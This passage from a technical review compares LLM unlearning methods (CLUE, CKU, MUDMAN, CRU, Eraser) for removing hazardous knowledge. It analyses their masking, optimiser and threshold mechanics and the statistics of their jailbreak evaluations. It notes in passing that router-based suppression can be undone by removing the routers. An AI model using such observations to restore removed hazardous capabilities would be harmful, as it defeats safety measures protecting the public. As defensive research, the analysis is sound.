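
### Turning the choice into a logic problem

Scores treat each neuron separately, but whether a neuron can safely change may depend on the others. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, changing one leaves the answer intact, but if the answer requires both, changing either one removes it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to account for these dependencies in *CLUE*.

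The method first extracts two circuits, which are small sets of a model's parts and connections that roughly reproduce its behaviour on some task. The forget circuit reproduces the harmful answers, and the retain circuit reproduces the useful ones.

CLUE then works out how the inputs to each part combine by disabling connections in a normal run of the model and, separately, restoring connections in a run on corrupted input. If a part needs all its inputs (an AND gate), disabling one has a large effect but restoring one does little. If any single input is enough (an OR gate), the reverse is true. Some parts add up their inputs, so both tests have an effect. For these parts, CLUE assumes that forgetting requires changing every input and retaining requires keeping every input.

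Each part becomes a variable that is true if unlearning should preserve it and false if unlearning should change it. CLUE converts the gates into logical clauses. If part C requires both A and B, for example, one clause is "A or not C", which rules out keeping C without A. The complete formula is

Φ = Φ_forget ∧ Φ_retain ∧ ¬output_forget ∧ output_retain

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The first two terms contain the clauses for the two circuits. The last two demand that the harmful output disappear and the useful output remain. A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true and false values that make such a formula true, then searches for a solution.

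Suppose the harmful output needs neurons A and B together, while either one is enough for the useful output. The solver can keep A and change B, or the reverse, and either choice blocks the harmful output while preserving the useful one. Two separate scores would mark both neurons as shared, because both contribute to both outputs. Now suppose either A or B is enough for the harmful output, while the useful output needs B and C. CLUE labels A a forget neuron because it must change, C a retain neuron because it must stay, and B a conflict neuron because it would have to do both.

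CLUE first trains the forget neurons for one epoch on the forget loss alone, then trains the conflict neurons for five epochs on the forget and retain losses together. All other weights stay frozen. The forget loss rewards refusals such as "I don't know" and does not use gradient ascent.

Chen and colleagues tested this on hazardous biology with Zephyr-7B-beta. Their retain set was SST-2, a task of judging whether text is positive or negative. They compared it with WAGLE, an earlier method that gives each weight one score combining both gradients.

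| | Weights changed | Accuracy on hazardous biology | Accuracy on SST-2 | Average on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 64.5% | 72.7% | 62.4% |
| WAGLE | 90% | 30.2% | 78.5% | 42.6% |
| CLUE | 56% | 28.7% | 89.3% | 45.7% |

CLUE did better than WAGLE on every measure here. Accuracy on SST-2 rose above the original because the second stage trains on that task. The loss of nearly 17 points on unrelated tasks matters more. In all twelve pairs of forget and retain sets that Chen and colleagues tried, the average on unrelated tasks fell from 62.4% or 66.4% to between 38.8% and 49.9%. The narrow retain sets probably explain part of this drop. CLUE treats a neuron as expendable if it appears in the forget circuit but is not essential to the retain circuit, even if many other skills depend on it.

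Adding retain tasks improved general ability, which with seven tasks matched the result of using MMLU as the retain set. But the added tasks also weakened forgetting, because more neurons came into conflict. A retain set covering everything a chatbot should be able to do would presumably create even more conflicts.

Conflicts were common even with one narrow task. For the biology material and SST-2, Chen and colleagues classed 44.08% of neurons as conflict neurons before unlearning and only 3.85% as forget neurons. These figures may not count individual neurons, because the paper defines the parts of a circuit as whole components, such as an MLP layer or one of an attention head's matrices, though it also reports conflict neurons inside nearly all MLP layers. A layer with thousands of neurons could easily serve two purposes even if no single neuron did.

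Treating the conflict neurons separately seems to help. In a test on WMDP-Cyber, Chen and colleagues let the second stage train all weights instead of only the conflict neurons. Accuracy on SST-2 fell by 26 points, while forgetting barely changed.

### Four neurons, three selections

A made-up layer of four neurons shows how much these methods can disagree. Neuron U contributes to useful answers, H to harmful ones, B to both and N to neither. The ratio here leaves out ε.

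| Neuron | Useful score | Harmful score | Ratio | Useful score alone | Ratio | Three-way sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.05 | freeze | freeze | freeze |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 | freeze | freeze | train on both losses |
| H | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6.0 | freeze | train | train on the forget loss |
| N | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.4 | train | freeze | freeze |

Suppose the first two methods freeze three of the four neurons. A useful score like CKU's then freezes B, U and H, because H's score of 0.10 is slightly higher than N's 0.05. Only N, the idle neuron, can change, so unlearning achieves almost nothing. Using the ratio instead leaves H trainable and freezes the other three.

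The effect of the three-way sort also depends on how the neurons are wired. Suppose either H or B alone can produce the harmful answer, while the useful answer requires both U and B. The sort freezes U and N, trains H on the forget loss, and then trains B on both losses. Selecting neurons by the ratio also fails under this wiring, because B can still produce the harmful answer after H has changed. Only the three-way sort can remove the harmful answer, but to do so it must change B, which the useful answer requires.

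A small denominator can also inflate the ratio. If N's useful score were 0.002 instead of 0.05, its ratio would be 10, and the method would train N rather than H. Setting ε to 0.05 changes the ratios to 0.38 for N and 4.0 for H, so the method sensibly chooses H again.

### Whether a neuron has one job

Sorting useful neurons from harmful ones works best if each neuron has a single function, which many interpretability researchers have doubted. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe each neuron's activation as contributing to several features, depending on the context. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activity into a larger number of simpler features.

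Several recent studies support using individual neurons to interpret models. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly.

In November 2026, Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's strong activations by what the neuron was doing in the network. Most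 neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the rest, though some had several unrelated ones.

In a related Anthropic study published the same month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

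This figure is less reassuring for unlearning than it seems, because a neuron can still serve unrelated subjects at different times. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John". It helps the model name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds one concept each time but uses the same down column for both, so freezing the column protects both facts and changing it puts both at risk.

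Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This should help useful knowledge survive some mistakes in the selection. But harmful knowledge is just as resilient, so the neurons that a mask freezes may be enough to preserve a harmful fact.

Masking single weights, as CKU appears to do, might avoid the problem of shared neurons. A mask could freeze the John neuron's down column and still let unlearning change the incoming weights that activate it on text about password cracking. However, each incoming weight reads one coordinate of the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models store many overlapping features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. If so, each coordinate carries parts of many features, so a single weight may be harder to assign to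 one subject than a whole neuron.

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. A reply later that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested whether they hold in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total. Three other families of models without mixture-of-experts layers showed the same pattern, with the number needed increasing between 1.4-fold and sixfold.

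These shares suggest that useful and harmful text share many neurons. If each token used a random 21.5% of the neurons, 20 tokens would together use about 99% of them. Real text does not use neurons at random, and similar passages probably reuse many of the same ones, so the true overlap could be much smaller. The reply did not include a comparison of harmful and useful text.

Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons seemed selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens between experts. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. This check has not yet been run on the Goodfire model, and its experts depend much less on which token they receive, so the result may not apply to it. The unlearning experiments above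 used ordinary models such as Llama-2-7B and Zephyr-7B, in which every token passes through every neuron of a layer.

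## Masking gradients while the model unlearns

At every training step, CKU masks the gradients after computing them and before updating the weights. The optimiser determines whether this keeps the protected weights fixed, and even weights that stay fixed can start to behave differently.

### CKU's training loop

Li and colleagues call the zeroing step gradient pruning. With their training settings filled in, the procedure is:

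1. Score the MLP weights on Alpaca and mark the top-scoring share of each layer as protected.
2. Pair each of AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts with an answer from a public uncensored model.
3. Take four pairs, cut the text at 2,048 tokens, and compute the log-probability that the model gives to each token of the answers.
4. Combine these into L_f, compute the loss L = max(0, λ + L_f) with λ = 1.5, and find its gradient for every weight.
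5. Set the gradient to zero for every protected weight.
6. Let the AdamW optimiser update the weights with a learning rate of 0.000004.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the model has seen every pair once, which takes 130 updates.

The term L_f measures how probable the harmful answers are:

L_f = average over pairs of Σ log p(answer token | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

Log-probabilities are never positive, so L_f is negative and falls as the answers become less probable. Minimising L therefore has the same effect as gradient ascent on the ordinary loss.

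The model still uses protected weights to compute its answers, and the error signal still passes back through them to earlier layers. They also take up optimizer memory, even though the protected weights never change, because AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight. If the mask protects 80% of Llama-2-7B's 4.3 billion MLP weights, their averages take up about 27 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

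CKU takes its loss from *Eraser* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier unlearning defence. Eraser surrounds each harmful prompt with random text, so that the model unlearns the answer however a jailbreak disguises the question. Without the random text, the success rate of one role-play jailbreak rose from 0.57% to 3.84%. CKU's formula contains the same symbol for a modified prompt, but Li and colleagues do not define it, so it is unclear whether CKU also adds random text.

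### When ascent stops

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so CKU needs the threshold λ. If ℓ is the ordinary loss, −L_f, the formula becomes L = max(0, λ − ℓ). The table shows the threshold's effect for λ = 1.5, with ℓ averaged per token. The second column is e^−ℓ, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens.

| ℓ | Typical token probability | L | Gradient |
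|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.0 | full |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.5 | full |
| 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | full |
| 1.6 | 0.20 | 0 | none |

The threshold works like a switch. The gradient does not shrink as ℓ approaches 1.5, but it vanishes once ℓ has passed it.

If the code applies the threshold to each batch's average loss, as the training loop suggests, exceeding it does not end the run either. Suppose four answers have losses of 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6. Their average is 1.2, so ascent continues on all four, even the one already past the threshold of 1.5. A batch that averages 1.6 produces no gradient, but ascent may resume with the next batch.

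The printed formula for L_f sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer without dividing by the number of tokens. Taken literally, this would prevent CKU from learning anything. A 200-token answer with an average loss of 1 per token has a total loss of 200, far above any sensible λ, so L would be zero from the start. Even at λ = 2.5, the highest value Li and colleagues tried, the model would train on a 200-token answer only if its typical probability per token were already above 98.8%, which is implausible for text that another model wrote.

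Their results fit a per-token average much better. Neither safety nor general ability changed when λ was below 1. Higher values made the model safer but less capable, and 1.5 gave the best balance. This would make sense if the model's average loss on the harmful answers started at about 1, because any lower threshold would already have been met. Lu and colleagues print the same sum for Eraser, but they report L_f values near −3 and test thresholds from 1 to 5, which also makes sense only for an average. CKU therefore probably averages over tokens, though checking its code would confirm this or rule it out. A threshold below the starting loss on the forget set does nothing, so anyone choosing λ for another model should measure that loss first.

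On this reading, CKU stops after a modest change, with the typical token probability falling from about 0.37 to 0.22. The average also doesn't show how the change is spread across tokens. In a 200-token answer, raising the loss by 0.5 on every token has the same effect on ℓ as raising it by 10 on just ten tokens. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, recommend aiming for a high loss on all the unwanted tokens rather than a very high loss on a few.

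Eraser's threshold has a different effect because its loss has two more terms, which keep the model's predictions close to the original's on harmless questions and on refusals. The harmless questions are about things mentioned in the harmful answers, because Lu and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model that had unlearned bomb-making could no longer list the ordinary uses of potassium nitrate, such as fertiliser. When the threshold switches off ascent, the model continues to train on these two terms, which can repair some of the damage. CKU's loss has no terms that pull the model back towards the original.

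Lu and colleagues also tested ascent without the extra terms. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 63.59% to 62.24% with ascent alone, but was 63.76% with the full method. When they replaced the harmful answers with random tokens, ascent alone cut the success rate of the role-play jailbreak from 19.61% to 5.38%, apparently because it damaged the model's general ability to follow instructions. With the two extra terms restored, the success rate was 19.03%. CKU relies on its mask and threshold to avoid the same kind of damage.

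### Frozen weights with changed inputs

Freezing the top-scoring weights preserves only their values. Li and colleagues write that it preserves the knowledge encoded in the model, but what a weight contributes also depends on its input, which comes from earlier layers that may have changed.

A two-layer example shows how this happens. The first layer has one trainable weight, w₁, and computes h = w₁x. The second is frozen and computes y = 3 × max(0, h − 0.5). A useful prompt gives x = 2.

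| w₁ | h | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (original) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Reducing w₁ by 20% cuts the output by 40%, and halving it reduces the second layer's output to zero. The frozen layer's parameters are the same in all three rows.

CKU leaves some weights trainable in every layer it unlearns, so protected weights in later layers receive altered inputs. If the mask covers single weights, a neuron's own unprotected weights can also change. Suppose 80% of the 4,096 weights in a neuron's gate row are frozen. The other 819 can each move by about 0.0005 during CKU's run, as calculated earlier. With inputs of size 1, these moves could shift the row's output by about 0.4 if they all pushed the same way, or by about 0.014 if their directions were random. A row of random weights of size 0.02 would typically give an output of about 1.3. Under gradient ascent, the shift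 probably lies between 0.014 and 0.4, because the updates follow the same objective but the inputs vary.

In the first-order sum from the opening section, freezing weight k removes the term g_k r_k. The terms for trainable weights remain, and each includes that weight's effect on everything downstream, frozen or not. To preserve a function rather than just the weight values, a developer has to measure it on retained data or include it in the loss.

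### How an optimiser can move a frozen weight

Under plain gradient descent, a weight with a gradient of zero stays put. AdamW adds two other ways for weights to move. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, each update has the form

θ ← θ − ηdθ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and d is the weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. The terms m̂ and v̂ are running averages of the gradient and its square, corrected for starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

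Weight decay does not depend on the gradient, so it shrinks masked weights along with the rest. PyTorch's default is 0.01, and Li and colleagues do not report what they used. At the default, CKU's run would shrink every protected weight by

130 × 0.000004 × 0.01 = 0.0000052

or about 5 parts in a million. A weight of 0.02 would move by 0.0000001, some 5,000 times less than a trainable weight can. This is harmless, but it grows with the length of the run and the settings. A run of 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1 would shrink every frozen weight by about 1%.

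When a mask changes during training, momentum (the running average m̂) can keep moving weights that the mask has just frozen. At the default settings, m̂ falls by only 10% per step, so a weight that has had a steady gradient moves about nine full steps further in total. According to the PyTorch documentation, optimisers still take a step when the gradient is zero, but skip a parameter that has no gradient at all. An example in the forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?* shows this with a single weight. However, PyTorch stores gradients for whole matrices, so a mask that protects scattered entries has to use zeros.

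CKU's mask avoids this problem because it is fixed before training. Protected weights never have a gradient, so their running averages stay at zero. However, when a batch passes CKU's threshold, every gradient becomes zero but momentum keeps moving the trainable weights, so the loss can overshoot λ. CLUE trains one group of neurons and then another, so it could have the original problem if both stages used the same running averages.

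The simplest safeguard is to copy the protected values back after every step. Turning off weight decay for masked matrices and clearing the optimizer's running averages whenever the mask changes would also work. With either method, comparing the protected weights with the originals after training is an easy way to check whether they changed.

The order of gradient clipping and masking can change how far the trainable weights move, though the frozen weights stay fixed either way. Clipping scales down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. Suppose the frozen weights' part of the gradient has length 8, the trainable weights' part has length 6, and the limit is 1. The total length is √(8² + 6²) = 10, so clipping before masking divides everything by 10 and leaves a trainable part of length 0.6. Masking first leaves a length of 6, which clipping reduces to 1. Under plain gradient descent,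 clipping first therefore makes the step 40% smaller. The order matters less under AdamW, which cancels any scaling that stays constant from step to step.

Sondej and colleagues tested a similar choice in their own method, which divides the gradient by its length at every step. They unlearned Python code from a tiny language model, briefly retrained it on the same kind of code, and measured the loss. A higher loss means more lasting unlearning. The loss was 8.51 when they divided before masking and 7.60 when they divided afterwards, each with a standard error of about 0.5. It was 4.80 without any scaling, so scaling clearly made a difference, though doing it before rather than after masking may not have.

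Rounding can cause the opposite problem, freezing weights that the mask leaves free. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a step of 0.000004 is rounded away. Only weights smaller than about 0.002 would change. Many training programs avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. Li and colleagues do not state which format they used, but anyone who reproduces CKU with its very low learning rate should check that the updates are not lost to rounding.

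### Training only the forget weights, or slowing the rest

Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, give a formula that covers most masks:

new weights = old weights + w ⊙ Δ

Here Δ is the update that unlearning would make without a mask, and w holds a number between 0 and 1 for each weight. CKU sets w to 0 for weights that matter to useful answers and to 1 for all others. Methods such as SIMU and GRIN instead set w to 1 only for weights that they link to the forget set.

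The two approaches differ most in how they treat idle weights, which matter to neither set. CKU usually trains them and the others freeze them. Training them can do harm even though their gradients are small, because AdamW rescales each update and an idle weight with a tiny, steady gradient can move as far as an important one. The weight may also be idle only on the data used for scoring, and needed for something that neither set covers.

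Training only forget-linked weights suits a narrow target with good examples, such as one person's records, because most of the model never changes. It suits a broad harmful subject less well, because if the forget set misses part of the subject, the weights behind that part may stay frozen. CKU's approach makes more sense when the developer has a wide sample of useful behaviour but can't list everything harmful, although its updates still come only from the harmful examples in the forget set.

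A soft mask uses values between 0 and 1, which slow a weight's updates without stopping them. This suits weights that contribute to both useful and harmful answers, because freezing them blocks the unlearning and training them freely does too much damage. FDCU, for instance, limits how much high-scoring weights change.

Soft masks have to multiply the update, as in the formula above, not the gradient. Suppose a weight has a steady gradient of 0.3 and a mask value of 0.1. Multiplying the gradient by the mask gives 0.03, but AdamW then divides this by its typical size, which is also 0.03, and takes a full step. CKU can mask gradients with AdamW because its mask sets them to zero, and they stay zero after the division.

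### Updating where both gradients agree

A fixed mask ignores the direction in which a weight moves, even though some changes to a high-scoring weight would improve useful answers and some changes to a low-scoring one would harm them. MUDMAN, a method from Sondej and colleagues, uses direction to choose which weights to update at each step.

MUDMAN computes two gradients, one for an unlearning loss that falls as the model forgets and one for the ordinary loss on the retain set. Training moves weights against both gradients to lower the losses. If the two gradients for a weight have the same sign, the unlearning step also lowers the retain loss, so MUDMAN applies it. Otherwise, MUDMAN sets the unlearning gradient for that weight to zero. Sondej and colleagues call this disruption masking.

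The invented figures below show the effect of one unlearning step on the retain loss, in units of the learning rate.

| Weight | Unlearning gradient | Retain gradient | Effect without a mask | Effect with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| B | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.06 | 0 |
| C | +0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Total | | | +0.01 | −0.05 |

Without a mask, the step raises the retain loss slightly, but blocking B makes the loss fall slightly instead. The rule also blocks C, because zero has no sign to match.

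This guarantee holds only to first order and only for the data used to compute the retain gradient. In a trained model, that gradient is small and noisy, and a single batch may give the wrong sign for many weights. MUDMAN therefore uses a running average of retain gradients over many batches. About half of all weights pass the test at any time, as would be expected by chance, so the pass rate alone does not show that the signs carry information.

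Sondej and colleagues worked with three small models, of 14 million, 135 million and about one billion parameters. They tried to remove either Python coding ability or knowledge of molecular biology, and tuned each version of their method, MUDMAN, over hundreds of runs. In the coding runs, they rejected any run that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05. After a relearning test, MUDMAN outperformed an earlier method, TAR, by 40%, and disruption masking accounted for most of the gain.

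The rest of MUDMAN deals with unlearning that only looks complete. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary ascent makes harmful circuits dormant, so they no longer show up in the gradient. To keep them detectable, MUDMAN trains a temporary copy of the model on the forget set, computes the unlearning gradient on that copy, and applies it to the main model. In gated models such as Llama, it changes only the gate matrices of the MLP layers. The researchers found that changing the down matrices, or the query and key matrices of the attention layers, did much more harm to general performance.

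Sondej and colleagues unsuccessfully tried a variant similar to CKU. It added up the absolute values of the retain gradients and avoided the weights with high totals, but unlike CKU, it ignored the size of the weight. The sign rule worked better. They point out that absolute values count helpful effects as damage. They ran this comparison only on the smallest model, with Python as the target, so the result may not carry over to a seven-billion-parameter chat model.

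In a later paper, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, two of the same researchers, Sondej and Yang (2025), question whether single weights are the right unit to filter. They found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. They then used the capital of Italy to predict which changes would cause such damage, and filtered those out. In the weight matrix they examined, filtering single weights left damage equal to 33% of the intended effect, while filtering whole rows and columns reduced it to 5%.

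This is probably because a weight's gradient is a sum of products, each multiplying an input to the matrix by an error signal at its output. A disruptive input therefore affects a whole column, and a disruptive error signal affects a whole row. Each row of a gate matrix belongs to one neuron, so this pattern favours masking whole neurons, together with some of their inputs, over the scattered weights that CKU appears to mask. However, the demonstration used only one fact, and when Sondej and colleagues deleted parts of a model outright, deleting single weights worked far better than deleting neurons.

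Sondej and Yang also found that small increases in retain loss may determine whether unlearning lasts. In 50 runs, relearning tests reversed only the unlearning that happened after the retain loss had risen by 0.1%. This supports using strict masks even when benchmark scores barely change.

MUDMAN needs retain data throughout training, while CKU needs it only once, for scoring. MUDMAN also uses more memory and compute than CKU because it keeps extra copies of the weights it changes and runs five forward or backward passes per step instead of two. It suits a developer who plans to publish a model's weights and wants the unlearning to withstand later fine-tuning.

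### Gating a frozen model

All of these masking methods produce one set of new weights, which is used for every prompt. Causal Routing for Unlearning (CRU) leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts how much of the model's activity it suppresses for each token.

CRU first runs the model on the forget set and records the output of the last four blocks. For each example, it averages this output over all tokens. It then selects the coordinates whose averages vary most across examples. Prenkaj and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they belong to the residual stream, not the hidden layer of an MLP.

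Next, CRU attaches a small network called a router to each of the four blocks. For every token, the router reads the block's output and gives each selected coordinate a gate value between 0 and 1, which multiplies it. Training adjusts only the routers, with the loss

average gate on forget text + c × (average gate on retain text − 1)²

The first term pushes the gates shut on forget text, and the second, weighted by c, keeps them open on retain text. A router that could not tell the two kinds of text apart would do best by holding every gate at 1 − 1/(2c), or 0.5 when c is 1. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the gates averaged between 0.01 and 0.06 on forget text and between 0.79 and 0.85 on retain text. A coordinate with a value of 2.0 would shrink to about 0.06 on forget text and 1.64 on retain text. The routers had learned to distinguish the two, but they also weakened the selected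 coordinates on retain text.

The loss depends only on average gate values, not on the model's answers, so two routers that close different coordinates can score equally well, as Prenkaj and colleagues point out. Gating the same number of coordinates at random left the model almost unchanged, so the choice of coordinates still matters.

Prenkaj and colleagues also tested CRU on 20 real public figures with Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Average ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's output, fell from 0.532 to 0.048 across three kinds of question. On adversarial questions it was 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the best competing method. But accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.1% to 63.6%, while the competing methods stayed within a point of the original. CRU also left the model slightly more exposed to tests of whether a given text was in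 its training data.

In a trial on three public figures, gating fewer coordinates worsened both forgetting and general ability. Gating the top 10% gave a recall of 0.055 and a general ability score of 0.418, while gating only the top 1% gave 0.101 and 0.354. Prenkaj and colleagues explain that the router compensates by closing the remaining gates further. Weight masks could have a similar effect, since gradient ascent has to reach the same threshold by changing fewer weights, though CKU's small steps limit how far each weight can move.

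CRU's main practical advantage is its low memory use. It needs no gradients or running averages for the base model, and it used about 14 gigabytes on TOFU, compared with 71 for competing methods. It is also reversible, because deleting the routers restores the original model exactly.

Reversibility is a serious weakness for safety, however. CRU leaves every weight that stored the knowledge in place, so the results show strong suppression rather than the removal that Prenkaj and colleagues conclude from the adversarial questions. Anyone who has the model's files can take the routers off, so CRU offers little protection for a model with published weights. It suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and may want to add, adjust or withdraw a restriction later. The same applies to the method in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*. That method adds a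 module smaller than 0.05% of the model, uses a soft gate to detect prompts about the target, and redirects the model's internal activity when the gate opens.

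## Choosing how many neurons to freeze and which layers to train

CKU has three main settings: the share of each layer to freeze, the layers to train and the loss threshold λ. Shi and colleagues, who developed CKU, chose the first two through sweeps on Llama-2-7B-Chat, retraining the model for each option. They ended up training less than 2% of the model. The sweeps leave it unclear how much of the benefit comes from the importance scores and how much from training so little of the model.

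### CKU's three sweeps

The sweeps measured safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that got an answer counted as harmful. An answer counted as harmful if it contained none of the phrases on a list of refusals. The attack was a simplified version of the GCG jailbreak, with three ready-made suffixes. The sweeps measured utility by average accuracy on standard benchmarks.

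The first sweep compared training every weight, training only the MLP layers and training everything except the MLP layers. Training only the MLP layers gave the lowest attack success rate and kept accuracy closest to the original model's. Shi and colleagues conclude that MLP layers matter most for both safety and utility. The accuracy result doesn't fit this conclusion well. If MLP layers hold most of the useful knowledge, training them freely should reduce accuracy more than training the rest of the model. The results are still a practical reason to unlearn in the MLP layers.

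The second sweep varied the neuron locking rate, CKU's name for the share of top-scored neurons in a layer that stay frozen. Attack success was lowest at a rate of 0.8. The paper describes this as a more than threefold improvement over "other unlearning states", which probably means the other locking rates. It gives no accuracy figures for this sweep. Shi and colleagues chose the mask's size by its effect on safety, although the mask is meant to protect useful knowledge.

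The third sweep kept the rate at 0.8 and trained one block of four MLP layers at a time. As the block moved deeper into the model, attack success fell and then rose again, while accuracy fluctuated twice. Training layers 8 to 12 kept accuracy highest, about 0.15% below the original model's, and improved safety more than fourfold.

The phrase "8 to 12" could mean five layers, counting both ends, or four. Programmers often number from zero and leave out the end of a range, which would make the block layers 8, 9, 10 and 11, or the ninth to twelfth layers counting from one. In the submitted version of the paper, Shi and colleagues include a diagram that counts from one and shows the MLPs of layers 11 and 12, which fits either reading.

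### What the chosen setting trains

Each MLP layer of Llama-2-7B has about 135.3 million weights. With four layers and 80% of their weights frozen, the number left to train is

4 × 135.3 million × 0.2 ≈ 108 million

or 1.6% of the model's 6.74 billion weights. With five layers it would be 135 million, or 2.0%.

| Setting | Trainable weights | Share of model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6.74 billion | 100% |
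| Everything except MLP layers | 2.41 billion | 36% |
| All MLP layers | 4.33 billion | 64% |
| All MLP layers, 80% frozen | 866 million | 13% |
| Four MLP layers, none frozen | 541 million | 8% |
| Four MLP layers, 80% frozen | 108 million | 1.6% |

Most of the protection in the final setting does not depend on the neuron scores. Leaving 28 MLP layers untrained freezes 3.8 billion weights, and leaving attention and the other non-MLP parts untrained freezes 2.4 billion more. The score-based mask freezes only another 433 million, about 6% of the model.

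Shi and colleagues do not report a run that trained the four layers without a mask, so it is unknown how much the mask helps once everything else is frozen. They also chose the locking rate before restricting training to those four layers. A rate that works well across 32 layers may be too high for four, because far fewer weights are left to train.

### Why safety might peak at a middle rate

Attack success has to return to the original level at a locking rate of 1, because nothing in the MLP layers can change. The better result at 0.8 than at lower rates is harder to explain, because a run with more trainable weights could, in principle, make all the same changes as a run with fewer.

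Shi and colleagues suggest that a badly chosen locking rate can disturb useful knowledge and so reduce safety. This is plausible, since recognising and refusing harmful requests is a useful ability. Their scoring could exaggerate the effect, because it counts garbled answers as harmful when they contain no refusal phrase. Accuracy figures for each locking rate would have helped show whether the models at low rates were damaged in this way.

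The number of trainable weights also affects how fast the model unlearns. Since AdamW limits each weight's move to roughly the learning rate η, one step raises the loss on the forget set, to first order, by at most about

η × Σ |g_k|

where g_k is the gradient for weight k and the sum runs over the trainable weights. Freezing a random 80% of them cuts this to about a fifth. Freezing the top-scored 80% probably cuts it further, because weights with large gradients on useful text tend to have large gradients on harmful text too. With few frozen weights, the model may pass the threshold λ after a small part of the forget set and learn little from the rest. At a rate of 0.8, it may need many more of the 520 examples to get there. The safety gain could then come from slower training on more varied examples, and a lower learning rate might achieve the same thing without a mask.

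Another explanation is that the scores pick the right weights to freeze. A random mask of the same size would test this, and Shi and colleagues did run one comparison with random selection. Attack success was 1.20% with SNIP scores and 2.16% with random selection. On AdvExtent, their test set of 417 harmful prompts, these rates correspond to 5 and 9 successes, compared with 17 for the original model. SNIP scores therefore reduced successes by twelve, and random selection reduced them by eight. The difference of four prompts is weak evidence. Even if every prompt that succeeded against the SNIP model also succeeded against the random-selection model, the other four would all succeed against the same model by chance one time in eight.

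Another method provides better evidence that the choice of weights can matter when their number is fixed. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tested several ways to select 3% of the MLP weights in a one-billion-parameter Llama model for editing. Three scores that favoured large weights reduced utility almost to zero, while the paper's own score kept it above 0.4. But when the paper varied the share of weights edited, it found no peak at an intermediate share. Editing 10% of the weights instead of 0.5% lowered the score for remembered material from 0.163 to 0.038 and utility from 0.544 to 0.143. This pattern would be expected if training more weights simply causes more forgetting and more damage. The test targeted fictional authors and did not involve jailbreaks, so it does not rule out a peak for CKU.

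The peak could also be noise. Shi and colleagues list one random seed for training and one for scoring, which suggests a single run per setting. If eight settings all had a true attack success rate of 2%, each would average about eight successes on 417 prompts. If their errors were independent, the lowest of the eight counts would average only four or five. That setting would appear to reduce successes nearly fourfold from the original model's 17, even though it was no better than the other seven.

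The paper's figures vary by amounts similar to the effects in the sweeps. Average accuracy for Llama-2-7B-Chat is 57.54% before unlearning, 57.51% after CKU in the main results and 57.85% with SNIP scores in the comparison with random selection. The last two runs may have used different layers, but the paper does not specify which. A drop of 0.15% is small, since four more wrong answers on one 500-question benchmark would lower a five-benchmark average by 0.16 points. In the main results, GCG success on AdvExtent fell from 4.08% to 1.68%, a 2.4-fold improvement compared with the fourfold gain in the layer sweep.

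In other studies, the noise between runs ranges from small to very large. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) ran its own unlearning method with three seeds, and its aggregate score had a standard deviation of at most 0.010. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) used four seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The runs stayed close for the first few unlearning steps and then steadily diverged, so a setting that lets training go further may also give less repeatable results.

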